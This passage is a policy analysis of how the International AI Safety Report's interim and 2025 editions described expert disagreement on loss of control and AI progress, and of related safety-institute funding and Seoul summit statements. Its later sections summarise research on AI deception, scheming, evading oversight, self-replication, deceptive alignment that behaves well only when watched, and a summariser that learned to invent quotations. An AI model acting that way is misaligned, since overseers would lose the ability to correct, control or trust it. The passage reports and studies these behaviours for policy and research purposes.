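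The survey also found far more agreement about safety research than about the pace of AI progress. Seventy percent of experts thought society should give AI safety research more priority than it did. But 35 percent would have felt most optimistic with slower AI progress over the next five years, 38 percent with faster progress and 27 percent with the current pace. The interim report mentions "broad expert agreement" that understanding AI better should be a priority, but gives no figure.

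### How far to trust the survey

Only 15 percent of the people contacted took part. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the results would overstate how worried researchers were. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this by describing the survey vaguely in the invitation and offering a $50 reward, and their checks did not find a large effect. Some critics were unconvinced, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the survey may have been biased towards an alarmist view. In the earlier survey, respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in academia and had weaker publication and citation records.

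The effects of wording are a more serious problem. When Grace and colleagues asked for the year in which machines would have a 50 percent chance of outperforming humans at every task, the answer was 17 years away. When they named the years and asked for probabilities, the equivalent answer was 34 years. They also asked some respondents when machines would be able to take over every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same milestone, but the 50 percent date was 2116 instead of 2047.

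The extinction results have a similar flaw. Extinction from losing control of AI is one kind of extinction from AI advances, so it cannot be more probable than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet the median was 10 percent for loss of control and 5 percent for AI advances overall, and the same thing had happened in 2022. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the figures are too rough to support a precise estimate.

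AI researchers are also not trained forecasters, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge. And their probability estimates don't show which risks worry them most, since a researcher could give extinction a 10 percent chance and still worry more about something that is already happening. When a later survey asked AI researchers to name the one thing that worried them most about AI, only 3 percent named a threat to human existence, while 11 percent named malicious use, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*.

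Despite these faults, the survey supports the rough conclusions that serious concern about losing control was too common among published AI researchers to be a fringe view, and that most of them did not expect a catastrophe. A minister would have learned more from these findings than from the phrase "some experts".

### Whether the writers used it

The interim report cites the survey in its section on loss of control, as one of three sources for the claim that "a subset of researchers" now thought sufficiently advanced agents could arrive sooner than expected. The other two are *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* and a written statement by Bengio to the US Senate. The report gives none of the survey's numbers there and does not cite the survey in its section on future progress.

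"A subset" is an odd description of the result, because the combined forecast of the whole sample had moved 13 years closer in one year. The citation is also loose, because the question was about machines that outperform people at every task, a much higher standard than being a capable agent.

The team almost certainly knew about the figures. Grace and colleagues name Bengio, Stephen Casper of the writing group, and Balaraman Ravindran, India's nominee to the Expert Advisory Panel, among the respondents. They also thank Mindermann for his help. The writers may have distrusted the numbers for the reasons above, or thought that percentages would make opinion look like measurement. But they could have printed the results with those caveats, as they did with other imperfect evidence. Because they left the results out, readers learned that experts disagreed but not how opinion was divided.

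### The only recorded dissent

The annex called "Differing views" takes up less than a page. It contains two notes, both from Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland.

In the first, he objected that the report's general tone was "excessively negative". He accepted that it described the future of AI as open, but thought the language could make readers think the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did. He worried that this would weaken the report's effect on policymakers. His point has some force, because people who think a problem is hopeless have little reason to spend money on it.

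In the second note, Seoighe asked that later editions assess how generative AI affects information, education and democracy, and cover regulation as well as technical solutions. He also wanted more on human rights assessments before anyone deploys an AI system, and called their absence a "significant omission".

Neither note in the annex mentions loss of control. The other panel members, who included officials and scientists from countries with very different AI policies, recorded no objection on any subject. This suggests that they found the description of the debate acceptable, since a member who thought the section exaggerated the danger or played it down could have objected in the annex.

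However, the panel members' silence does not show that they agreed about the risk, because the section's broad wording gave them less need to dissent. The section includes the view that loss of control is implausible, the view that it is likely, and one in between, so almost anyone could find their own opinion in it. A specific estimate, such as a 10 percent probability, would have given panel members something definite to reject.

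The annex was also open only to the panel, so writers and senior advisers, who included some of the best-known opponents in the debate, had no equivalent place to register an objection. The contributors write in the executive summary that "we continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", about both capabilities and risks. According to the disclaimer, the text does not represent the views of any particular contributor, including the chair. An outsider who wants to know what any of the 75 experts thought about loss of control therefore has to look up what that expert published elsewhere.

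### The case for precaution

In its conclusion, the interim report argues that because AI is likely to affect many parts of life profoundly and progress might continue to be rapid, the precautionary principle implies an urgent need "to put resources into understanding and addressing these risks". This argument for funding research does not depend on settling the disputes over loss of control or the pace of progress. It does not require loss of control to be likely, or experts to agree about it, and it requires only that rapid progress be possible, which many of the sceptics could have granted.

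The same principle could have supported much stronger measures, such as halting the development of more capable models until somebody could show they were safe. The interim report does not explain why precaution should lead to spending rather than restrictions. Research funding was the option the fewest governments would have opposed, and it was also in researchers' interest.

Few ministers are likely to have read the sentence. It appears near the end of the main text, but the executive summary's separate conclusion omits it while repeating much of the same wording. In the UK government's announcement, only John McDermid, a senior adviser, mentioned the principle. He said the findings would be especially relevant to "those wishing to apply" it, which left readers to decide whether to do so.

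Bengio was more direct when he wrote under his own name. On his website, he argued that the disagreements should motivate more research. He also wanted societies to start shaping the course of AI "as soon as possible", partly because the timeline to human-level AI was uncertain.

### How the press presented the disagreement

Journalists mostly followed the official announcement, in which the UK government said the report highlighted "a lack of universal agreement among AI experts" on current capabilities, how they might develop and the likelihood of extreme risks. This is a very weak claim, since a single dissenter is enough to prevent universal agreement.

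Computer Weekly's *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety* repeated most of that sentence in its opening paragraph and put the disagreement in its headline. Landi (2024), in *AI experts 'uncertain' on technology's future, report says*, also wrote that there was no universal agreement, but the headline described the experts as uncertain. Experts can disagree while each is sure of their own answer, and they can also agree that none of them knows. The interim report describes some of both disagreement and uncertainty, and the survey by Grace and colleagues suggests that both were common.

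The two articles and the government's announcement all omitted the one point about loss of control on which experts broadly agreed, that existing systems could not cause it. They also left out the projection for 2026, the most concrete information available about the pace of progress. Readers learned that experts disagreed, but not the details of the disagreement or what evidence the experts had.

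The coverage was not especially bleak, despite Seoighe's concern about its tone. Landi began with the possible benefits of AI and ended the summary of the findings by saying that nothing about AI's future was inevitable. Both articles also conveyed that more research or a better understanding was needed, so a reader could have found a reason to fund research as easily as a reason to wait.

Landi made one mistake, writing that the experts nominated by governments had compiled the report, when they had only advised on its scope and commented on drafts. Readers could easily have concluded that the governments' own representatives could not agree on the dangers of AI.

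The vague wording lasted beyond the first week of coverage. In September 2024, Chinasa Okolo, a member of the writing group, summarised the findings for the Brookings Institution, a US think tank. Okolo (2024), in *Examining the capabilities and risks of advanced AI systems*, wrote that experts variously expected slow, rapid or extremely rapid progress and had "different views" on the risk of losing control. She did not say how many experts held each view, and the report did not give those numbers either.

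## Safety institute funding in 2023 and 2024 and the report's part in it

The UK, the US and Canada all committed money to safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI and study its risks, before the interim report came out on 17 May 2024. The report's findings therefore cannot have been the basis for those decisions. Little new money followed in the rest of 2024, and no known statement links it to the interim report.

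| Date | Decision | Amount | Main reasons given | Report or commission cited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April 2023 | UK funds an AI taskforce | £100m | National capability, growth, safe adoption | No; the commission came six months later |
| 2 November 2023 | UK turns the taskforce into its AI Safety Institute | The taskforce's 2024–25 funding, every year for the rest of the decade | Testing advanced AI and avoiding surprises | The commission, as work the institute would support |
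| 9 March 2024 | US funds its institute | Up to $10m | Leadership in standards; balancing innovation with safety | No known link |
| 16 April 2024 | Canada budgets for an institute | C$50m over five years | Understanding and protecting against AI risks | No |
| 17 May 2024 | Interim report published | – | – | – |
| 22 May 2024 | UK announces safety research grants | £8.5m | Safety research to underpin regulation | No known link |
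| 12 November 2024 | Canada launches its institute | The same C$50m | Expert warnings about misuse; the Bletchley Declaration | No |

### Money committed before the interim report

The UK's first £100 million was mainly meant to give the country its own capability in the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and had little to do with the kind of risks the report would cover. In the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, ministers argued that wide use of these models could triple national productivity growth. They planned to spend the money on infrastructure and on buying AI for public services. They also promised work on safety, partly because the public and businesses would not adopt a technology they did not trust.

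The emphasis soon moved towards safety. Ian Hogarth, the taskforce's new chair, described the job as an important mission ahead of the first global summit on AI safety, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. By November 2023, before anyone had commissioned the report, ministers were counting the whole £100 million as funding for AI safety and claiming that no other country spent as much.

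On 2 November 2023, the day it set out the report's mandate, the UK government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a government policy paper, promised the institute long-term funding. Ministers argued that companies could build powerful systems faster than anyone could make them safe, and that governments could not write effective rules for a technology they did not understand. They also thought only governments could run some tests, because testing for national security risks requires very sensitive knowledge.

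As part of this case, the policy paper mentions that "some experts" feared humanity could lose control of advanced systems, and it makes loss of control one of four areas for the institute's early tests. Ministers funded the institute knowing that experts disagreed. In her foreword, Michelle Donelan, then the science and technology secretary, admitted that the existence of some risks was "contentious and polarising", but wrote that the government was "not waiting to react".

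The evidence of the risks cited for the decision came from the government's own review of the science, a discussion paper published in October 2023, rather than from Bengio's review.

The policy paper covers the commission in a passage about international partners. Ministers expected the institute, as host of the secretariat, to use its own research to inform the report. The UK's spending on its institute therefore helped produce the report. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to a House of Lords committee dated the same day, Donelan (2023) repeated several of the reasons for the institute but did not mention the report.

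The promise of funding for the rest of the decade depended on the institute continuing to demonstrate a need for that much public money. A later edition of the report could help it do so, for example by finding that the risks had grown. Later budgets could therefore rest on the report, although the 2023 decision could not.

In the US, four senators asked for $10 million for the new institute on 5 January 2024, almost four weeks before the UK published the rules for writing the report. *Young Leads Effort to Ensure U.S. Leadership in AI Innovation* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2024) presented the institute as part of an effort to keep the country ahead in setting standards. Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding* gives the amount as "up to" $10 million. In it, Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, called the money a "down payment on balancing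 safety with AI innovation".

President Biden signed the $10 million in funding into law in March as part of a $460 billion package, according to Ripon Advance's *Young, Rounds applaud $10M in approved funding*. By April, the Federation of American Scientists (2024) was urging Congress to grant a further $47.7 million that the institute's parent agency had requested for AI research, standards and testing. Both the signing and the federation's appeal came before the interim report.

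Canada's decision came closest to the report's publication. On 7 April (Rutka, 2024, *Federal government announces support for AI priorities*), Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced C$50 million for a safety institute as part of a C$2.4 billion AI package, which he presented mainly as a source of growth and well-paid jobs. About C$2 billion of the package was for computing power, 40 times as much as for the institute.

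The Government of Canada's *Budget 2024* (2024) followed on 16 April. It justifies the institute in two sentences, as a way to ensure the safe development and use of AI and to help Canada understand the risks. The pages on AI mention neither the report nor the Bletchley summit. Canadian officials may have had some idea of the interim report's contents, because Expert Advisory Panel members saw drafts, but there is no evidence that a draft affected the budget.

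### Money committed after it

Canada's government set the amount and purpose of the funding in April 2024, before the interim report was published. Parliament finished passing the budget after the report, and the act received royal assent on 20 June 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Budget approval for the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. The act's later date therefore does not show that the report led to the funding.

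The institute's launch in November is a better test because ministers had had six months to read the interim report. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) cites warnings from unnamed "experts" about disinformation, cyberattacks and election interference as grounds for the institute, and presents its international work as building on the Bletchley Declaration. The release also quotes Bengio, who called substantial investment in safety research "essential", and lists his posts in Montreal but not his role as chair of the report.

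Officials at Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada made a similar case later that month in a briefing for the responsible minister, the *Question Period Note* (2024). They cited the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul summit, and argued that Canada needed to understand AI's risks better because nobody fully understood its capabilities. This argument uses uncertainty to justify spending and resembles the precautionary argument in the interim report's conclusion, but the briefing does not mention the interim report either.

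The omission is surprising, because a review with a Canadian chair and a call for research spending would have suited the Canadian government. One likely explanation is that ministers find it easier to cite a declaration their own government has signed than a review that no government has approved. Bengio may still have influenced the decision as an adviser to the Canadian government, but that would not mean the government used the report.

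The UK made the only new commitment on the list after 17 May. On the second day of the Seoul summit, five days after the interim report, Donelan announced £8.5 million in grants for safety research, according to the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*. The AI Safety Institute would run the programme with the country's research funding bodies, starting with about £4 million for around 20 projects, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*.

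The grants were announced five days after the interim report was published, which is too short a time to design a programme with several partners. The report could still have been a reason for the grants, because the secretariat's staff at the institute knew the text long before publication and the grants' purpose fits its conclusion. But no known document gives the report as a reason for them.

### The UK postponed a law and kept spending

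In February 2024 the UK government had to decide whether to regulate the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI. It had published a white paper, or statement of proposed policy, in March 2023 and received 409 written responses. Its reply, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), makes a strong case for binding rules. Ministers warned that competition between companies might undermine voluntary safety promises, and that existing laws often did not cover the developers of these systems. They expected every country to want mandatory rules eventually.

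They nevertheless decided not to legislate yet. They wrote that AI would require legislation "once understanding of risk has matured", but that legislating too soon might miss the real risks, quickly become outdated or stifle innovation. Computer Weekly reported that the tech industry welcomed this approach.

Ministers therefore tied binding rules to better evidence, but it is less clear that they tied them to the report. They wrote that the report would help to "underpin" the government's assessment of AI's capabilities and risks. They came close to using the report to defer the law, because the law had to wait for better understanding and the report would supply some of it.

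But ministers did not connect the report to binding rules. The section on those rules does not mention it. The 2024 plan lists the first edition under international collaboration and an update on possible duties for developers, due by the end of the year, under domestic regulation. It assigns the task of informing regulation to the AI Safety Institute. These passages do not make the update or a future law depend on the report's findings.

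The response therefore falls just short of deferring use. Ministers cited uncertainty as a reason to wait, but they relied on their own assessment of it, three months before the interim report existed. A week before the report was commissioned, Sunak had also promised not to "rush to regulate", and the response repeats the phrase. The report cannot have caused a policy that predates its commission, although a later minister could have used it to defend that policy.

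Better evidence would not have been enough anyway. Before proposing a law, the government wanted to be satisfied on several points:

- Existing safeguards were no longer adequate.
- Companies could not all be relied on to carry out voluntary measures effectively.
- Existing legal powers could not deal with the risks.
- Targeted rules would reduce the risks significantly without unduly harming innovation and competition.

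Research can help with the first point and parts of the others. But how much harm to innovation is "undue" is a political judgement, and the commission did not allow the report to recommend an answer. Ministers also never explained how to tell when understanding had "matured". Because they set no date or standard of evidence, no edition of the report could have shown that it was time for a law.

In the response, ministers acknowledged that the likelihood of "autonomy risks", which include AI agents reducing human control, "is debated", but still argued that their proposed duties for developers would help to address these risks. They mentioned the dispute over timelines only in the glossary, noting that some companies expect AI to match or exceed humans at most economically valuable work within twenty years, while other experts expect this many decades later, if ever.

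On the day it postponed the law, the government announced over £100 million for AI research and regulation. Most of it was not safety funding. It included £80 million for nine research hubs working on subjects from healthcare to mathematics, and £10 million to help regulators build expertise. But ministers also said the government urgently needed to know more about powerful AI, and they gave the safety institute that task. The science and technology department's AI staff, including the institute's, had grown from about 20 to over 160 during 2023, and ministers planned for more than 270 in 2024.

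The government was thus still following Sunak's approach of October 2023, delaying a law while paying for research. Doing both is consistent, since a government that does not know what to require of companies can reasonably pay to find out. The risk is that it keeps funding research instead of deciding, especially when nobody has defined how much evidence is enough. Canada's 2024 budget, by contrast, funded the country's institute and also set aside C$5.1 million to begin enforcing an AI law that parliament had not yet passed.

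Sunak's party lost power in July 2024, before the update on developers' duties was due.

### What leaders and ministers said in Seoul

When the interim report came out, Donelan predicted that it would play "a substantial role" in discussions at the Seoul summit on 21 and 22 May, according to the UK government.

Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the main declaration, the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), on the first day. In the text, published by the UK government, they supported "existing and ongoing efforts" to create or expand safety institutes, which by then included efforts in the UK, the US and Canada. They did not mention the report or promise new money.

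The leaders did mention the report in an annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). They intended to use assessments such as the report "to guide and align our respective policies, where appropriate". This was the strongest endorsement the report received at the summit, and the only one that connected it directly to national policy. It was also very easy to comply with, because each government could decide what was appropriate and the leaders did not name a finding that should change anyone's policy.

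The annex also stated the aim of building an international network of institutes, which first met in San Francisco that November. The leaders argued for closer cooperation because AI safety needed a reliable body of evidence. The report was one example of how to build a shared understanding, but the case for a network did not depend on it.

Ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a longer statement on the second day. China supported the report but did not join the statement. The full text is in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The ministers "note the publication" of the interim report and its work towards a shared understanding of the risks, and look forward to the final version. In diplomatic language, noting a document means acknowledging that it exists, without necessarily endorsing it.

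The ministers said more about loss of control, though they did not use the term. They recognised that AI systems could pose severe risks if able or inclined to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They wanted more data on such risks but accepted the need to prevent them at the same time. Unlike the UK government's February response, the statement does not make action conditional on a mature understanding of the risks.

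The ministers' most concrete plan was to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without mitigation, aiming to develop proposals before the next summit, in France. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this as the main result of their meeting. The plan appears right after the paragraph about the interim report, but the ministers did not say that it followed from the report's findings. They could not have taken a threshold for loss of control from the interim report anyway, because it did not estimate the probability of that risk.

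None of the three Seoul texts commits money or promises legislation on the basis of the report. They count as praise without a decision, although the leaders' promise to let the report guide their policies gave later governments a standard to meet.

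## What the January 2025 report said about loss of control and the pace of progress

The final version that ministers in Seoul had looked forward to came out on 29 January 2025, four weeks after the deadline in the UK government's rules. The number of contributors had grown from 75 to 96 and the writing group from 16 people to 29. The OECD had gained a seat on the Expert Advisory Panel. The new senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who now warned about its dangers, and Daron Acemoglu, an economist who doubted that AI would transform the economy soon.

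Bengio also dropped the ban on company input. Fourteen companies and 19 civil society groups reviewed the text. The companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu, but not OpenAI, although much of the new evidence came from its models. The UK government states on its web page for the edition that there was "no industry or government influence over the content", but also that the chair and writers included feedback where needed. Changing a sentence at a company's request would be a kind of influence, so officials presumably meant that no company had a vote.

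The 2025 Report also had a new structure for policymakers, with each risk section covering what had changed since May 2024, the main gaps in the evidence and a "key challenge for policymakers". On loss of control, it described the disagreement among experts, as the interim report had, and also identified research that might narrow that disagreement.

### No recorded dissent

The interim report ended with an annex of differing views, but the contents list of the 2025 Report shows no such annex. No known statement explains why. Recording a dissent was optional under the rules, so the most likely reason is that nobody asked for an annex.

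Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish nominee and the only dissenter in 2024, seems to have got much of what he wanted. In Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025), he said Ireland had objected to how earlier drafts treated human rights, and that the UK team had dealt with this in later versions. Susan Leavy, an AI ethicist in Dublin, had also joined the senior advisers. Seoighe did not repeat his other complaint, that the tone was too negative.

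The official notice on Bengio's advisory panel, which the UK government updated in July 2025, still allowed for dissent. The missing annex therefore suggests only that no panel member objected strongly enough to put it in writing. This means little for loss of control, because the panel had recorded no objection to the interim report's section on it either, and the new section was almost as broad.

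### Passive and active loss of control

The 2025 Report defines loss of control as one or more AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. This definition drops the interim report's requirement that the systems cause harm and adds the condition about regaining control. The 2026 Report's description of loss of control also involves AI systems operating outside anyone's control, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

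The International AI Safety Report then distinguishes two ways this could happen. In passive loss of control, people hand important decisions to AI systems and stop supervising them properly, either because the decisions are too fast, complex or opaque to check or because people trust the systems. Psychologists have documented many cases of people complacently following automated recommendations. Competing companies or governments may also delegate more than they would like to.

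In active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, for example by hiding what they are doing or making it hard to shut them down. Someone may have designed or instructed them to do this, or it may be an unintended result of their training. Researchers have studied the unintended case the most.

The rest of the section deals with active scenarios, and the report acknowledges that passive ones have received "particularly limited study". The one point on which experts agreed was that existing AI could not cause loss of control. The body of the section limits this agreement to active loss of control, but the executive summary extends it to loss of control in general. The difference matters because a passive loss of control could involve an AI system that cannot outwit its overseers, if people trusted it enough to stop checking it. Tests of what AI can do would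 therefore give a government little warning of it.

### Ten capabilities

According to the 2025 Report, active loss of control depends on whether future AI systems will have capabilities that could undermine human control, and whether any of them would use those capabilities to do so. The report lists ten such capabilities that researchers had proposed.

| Capability | What the AI system could do |
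|---|---|
| Agent capabilities | Make and carry out long plans in several fields, using tools and delegating tasks |
| Deception | Systematically create false beliefs in others |
| Scheming | Find ways to reach goals by evading oversight |
| Theory of mind | Infer and predict people's beliefs, motives and reasoning |
| Situational awareness | Use information about itself, how people can modify it and where it is running |
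| Persuasion | Persuade people to do or believe things |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Make or maintain copies of itself and adapt how it does so |
| AI development | Modify itself or develop more capable AI systems |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | Develop and use cyberweapons |
| General R&D | Do research and develop technology in many fields |

Nobody knew which combination of capabilities, if any, would be enough for loss of control. The answer would depend on the situation, because an AI system with access to critical infrastructure needs less skill to do damage than one without it. Better oversight would increase the skill needed, and some advances in AI might improve oversight.

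Companies want to sell several of the ten capabilities. Businesses want AI agents that can plan, use tools and finish long projects alone, and laboratories want AI that can do research. These capabilities would therefore probably grow even if every developer took loss of control seriously.

Most of the new evidence came from o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. Before the release, OpenAI tested the model for all ten capabilities or commissioned others to do so, and the testers found rudimentary versions of several. One outside organisation reported that o1 had the basic capabilities needed for simple scheming. The International AI Safety Report describes the overall growth since May 2024 as "modest".

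These results are about what o1 could do, so they cannot show what it would tend to do in ordinary use. Researchers also lacked widely accepted tests for many of the capabilities and disagreed about how to interpret the results. Researchers at leading AI companies had proposed many of the capabilities, and OpenAI had arranged the tests. The International AI Safety Report warns that economic incentives may bias what companies find out about their own products, and it describes evidence from independent evaluators as especially valuable.

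### Why an AI system might use them

An AI system could undermine human control because a person told it to. A few AI researchers had argued that humanity should make way for superior AI, and other people might want to cause harm or protect a system from interference. One motivated person with a capable enough system might succeed. The report found little research on safeguards against such attempts and little evidence about how many people would make them.

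Most of the debate was about misalignment, an AI system's tendency to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with what people intend. Existing systems were already misaligned to some degree. For example, an early version of one leading chatbot threatened some of its users. It was unclear whether such faults were early signs of more serious ones.

One suggested cause is goal misspecification, the mismatch between what developers reward and what they want. The interim report had also described this problem. In one experiment, people with little time rated an AI system's summaries. The system learned to write more convincing but less accurate summaries, some with invented quotations that the raters thought were real. As AI takes on harder tasks, people will probably find its work harder to judge. But human feedback had also made AI systems much less likely to produce offensive text, and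 researchers had some evidence that AI could help people give faster or more accurate feedback.

Another is goal misgeneralisation, in which the feedback is right but the system learns the wrong goal from it. Researchers rewarded an AI system for picking up a coin in a video game. The coin was always in the same place, so the system learned to go there, and it ignored the coin when they moved it. More varied training usually reduces such errors, and there was little evidence that they were a major cause of misalignment in general-purpose AI.

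A more capable system could also misgeneralise in a way that a simple one cannot. The report compares this to a dog that is told off for jumping on the sofa and learns to stay off only while its owner is home. If an AI system can work out when people are watching, it may learn to behave well only then. This would be a form of deceptive alignment, meaning misalignment that is hard to detect because the system at first appears to do what people want. Researchers had some evidence that standard safety techniques could not easily detect and remove deceptive alignment once it was present, but they had mostly studied it in artificial settings and did not know how likely it was to arise in practice.

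The January 2025 report again discusses the mathematical arguments that capable agents would resist interference. It adds that nobody could directly observe a general-purpose AI model's "goals", or even define them well, although those arguments depend on the concept. Experiments that might test the theory on language models had only recently begun.

The International AI Safety Report presented evidence on both sides of almost every point. The case for concern had become more specific since May 2024, and now included named capabilities, test results and mechanisms that researchers had demonstrated on a small scale. But no study had yet connected those mechanisms to a general-purpose AI system escaping human control outside the laboratory, and researchers had described how loss of control could lead to catastrophe only in general terms.

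### Three groups of experts

The 2025 Report describes expert opinion almost exactly as the interim report did. At one end are those who find loss of control implausible, and at the other are those who think it will probably happen. Between them is a group that sees a "modest-likelihood risk" but still takes it seriously because the harm could be very severe.

The International AI Safety Report gives a time frame for the disagreement about loss of control in some places but not in others. The executive summary describes disagreement about loss of control "within the next several years", and the body of the section describes disagreement about active loss of control over the same period. The box at the start of the section gives no time frame. An expert who thinks loss of control is implausible by 2030 but likely by 2060 would therefore fall into different groups depending on the passage.

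Like the interim report, the January 2025 report does not include the number of experts who hold each view. Its description would be accurate whether 5% or 90% of experts considered loss of control likely.

The labels also have no fixed meanings, unlike the terms in the IPCC's calibrated language. Two experts who both put the risk at 1 percent could end up in different groups, because one might call that risk implausible and the other might call it modest and worth a great deal of preparation.

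The labels also don't show why experts hold their views. One expert may consider loss of control implausible within several years because the necessary capabilities are a long way off. Another may expect those capabilities soon but trust developers to train AI systems that do not misuse them. The first reason applies only for a limited time, and the second depends on safety research that needs funding.

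In one respect the 2025 Report came closer to the IPCC's practice, because the writers tried to explain the disagreement. They suggest that it stems partly from the difficulty of interpreting the available evidence and extrapolating from it, and they name the main gaps:

- tests of current capabilities and how fast they are improving
- analysis of which capabilities would be enough for loss of control
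- observations of misalignment in existing AI systems
- studies of when alignment becomes easier or harder as AI improves
- more realistic mathematical models

A minister could turn this list into a research programme without first deciding which group of experts was right.

### How the risk depends on the pace of progress

The International AI Safety Report says that if AI progress is extremely rapid, it is "impossible to rule out" that AI systems will gain the capabilities needed for loss of control within several years. If progress is slower, it says they are "unlikely" to gain them in that time.

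This goes further than the interim report's section because it connects the dispute over loss of control to the dispute over timelines. It also implies that "rapid" progress is reassuring, since if AI keeps improving quickly, but not extremely quickly, the capabilities will probably not arrive within several years.

The statement is only about capabilities. Active loss of control would also require an AI system to use those capabilities against human control, so its probability can't be higher than the probability of the capabilities arriving.

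The International AI Safety Report does not give a probability for extremely rapid progress. Without that number, we can infer almost nothing about the overall risk from the conditional claim. The overall chance that the capabilities arrive is the chance of extremely rapid progress times the chance of the capabilities in that case, plus the same product for slower progress. The table shows this calculation for three invented sets of numbers.

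| Chance of extremely rapid progress | Chance of the capabilities if it happens | Chance of the capabilities if it does not | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 2% | 2.4% |
| 20% | 50% | 5% | 14% |
| 60% | 80% | 10% | 52% |

All three rows are consistent with the wording. "Impossible to rule out" is true of any probability above zero, and even "unlikely," as the IPCC defines it, can mean a probability of up to 33 percent.

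The International AI Safety Report does not define "extremely rapid" either, in terms of test scores, computing power or anything else. If it means fast enough to produce such capabilities within a few years, the conditional claim is close to true by definition. The claim would be more useful if it used a separate measure of pace, such as the length of task an AI agent can complete, because governments could then monitor that measure and know when the reassuring case no longer applied.

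The International AI Safety Report points out that if progress is extremely rapid and deceptive alignment is common, waiting until the risk of losing control is clear might not leave enough time to prepare. It also tells policymakers to consider the costs of preparation and the possibility that the risk never materialises. The report calls this choice between preparing early and waiting the evidence dilemma. For loss of control, the difficulty of the choice depends largely on how fast AI will improve.

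### How much computing power to expect

The 2025 Report gives the same range for the pace of progress as the interim report. Capabilities could advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly "in the coming months and years", and both expert opinion and the available evidence support each possibility. The report is much more definite about the resources that developers would put into AI.

| | Interim report | 2025 Report |
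|---|---|---|
| Growth in training compute | 4x a year | 4x a year |
| Growth in training data | 2.5x a year | 2.5x a year |
| Gain in training efficiency | 1.5x to 3x a year | 3x a year, with more uncertainty than the other figures |
| Training compute by the end of 2026 | 40 to 100 times 2023's largest | About 100 times 2023's largest |
| Total efficiency gain by the end of 2026 | 3 to 20 times | About 27 times |

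Multiplying the last two figures in the right-hand column gives a 2,700-fold increase in effective training compute by the end of 2026. The interim report's figures, published eight months earlier, had implied an increase of between 120- and 2,000-fold. The January report also extended the trend to 2030, when the largest training runs would use about 10,000 times as much compute as those of 2023.

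At fourfold annual growth, training compute increases a hundredfold in about 3.3 years and 10,000-fold in twice that time. The capabilities chapter names GPT-4 as the baseline, which makes it clearer than in the interim report. But OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's training compute, and according to the report, estimates for such models are expected to be accurate only within a factor of five. At fourfold growth, an error that large would move the date of the hundredfold increase by more than a year.

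The writers considered this much growth "likely feasible". This judgment was an advance on the interim report, which had described the obstacles without judging whether they would stop scaling. It rests largely on one 2024 study by Jaime Sevilla and others at Epoch AI, a research institute that also employed two members of the writing group. The study covers four physical constraints.

| Constraint | Estimate for 2030 |
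|---|---|
| Electricity | The largest training runs would need 1 to 5 gigawatts |
| Chips | Enough for a training run 100,000 times the size of GPT-4's |
| Data | Enough for 1,000 to 10 million times, if developers also use images, audio and other material besides text |
| Moving data between chips | Would make training runs impossible somewhere between 10,000 and 10 million times |

At the pessimistic end of these ranges, developers would run out of data well before reaching 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, and would hit the limit on moving data between chips just as they reached that level. The projection therefore depends on the middle of extremely wide estimates. It also depends on investors continuing to fund scaling, and the report said it was uncertain whether the returns would justify the investment. The report considered it more likely than not that the pace of scaling would become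 unsustainable after the 2020s.

### What the computing power would achieve

Knowing how much compute will increase is not enough to predict how capable the resulting AI will be. The scaling laws had held as compute grew by a factor of a million to a billion. News reports had claimed that scaling was already breaking down, but the International AI Safety Report said that nobody had established this scientifically.

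Test scores had risen quickly since the interim report. People without a doctorate-level background in the subject mostly fail one set of biology, chemistry and physics questions, even with internet access. GPT-4 scored 33 percent on these questions in June 2023, slightly better than guessing. GPT-4o scored 49 percent in May 2024, and a preview version of o1 reached 70 percent that September, about the level of experts with a PhD. On the mathematics test MATH, GPT-4 had scored 42.5 percent and o1 scored 94.8 percent.

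OpenAI had achieved much of this by letting o1 work on each problem for longer. The model writes out a long chain of thought, breaking the problem into steps and trying different approaches before answering. The report calls this inference scaling, because the extra computing power goes into using the model rather than training it. In two studies, performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the computing power used on each problem, so each improvement of the same size required several times as much. This gave developers another way to improve performance if larger training runs stopped doing so.

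Sceptics could still point to odd failures. When researchers added plainly irrelevant sentences to primary school mathematics problems, the accuracy of a preview version of o1 fell by 17.5 percent. Some of them concluded that such models cannot reason logically and rely on memorised patterns. Other researchers pointed to models that had solved problems whose answers were not in their training data, including at medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. The report notes that both groups could be right, because a model may memorise some things and reason about others.

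Evidence on how well AI can do AI research was also mixed. In one experiment, AI agents and expert engineers worked on the same open-ended research engineering tasks. The agents did better than the engineers when both had two hours or less, but worse when both had eight. If AI could do a large part of this work, it might speed up its own development, which is one way progress could become extremely rapid. The writers say that the effect on the pace of progress had received little study, though it matters a great deal for their conditional claim about loss of control.

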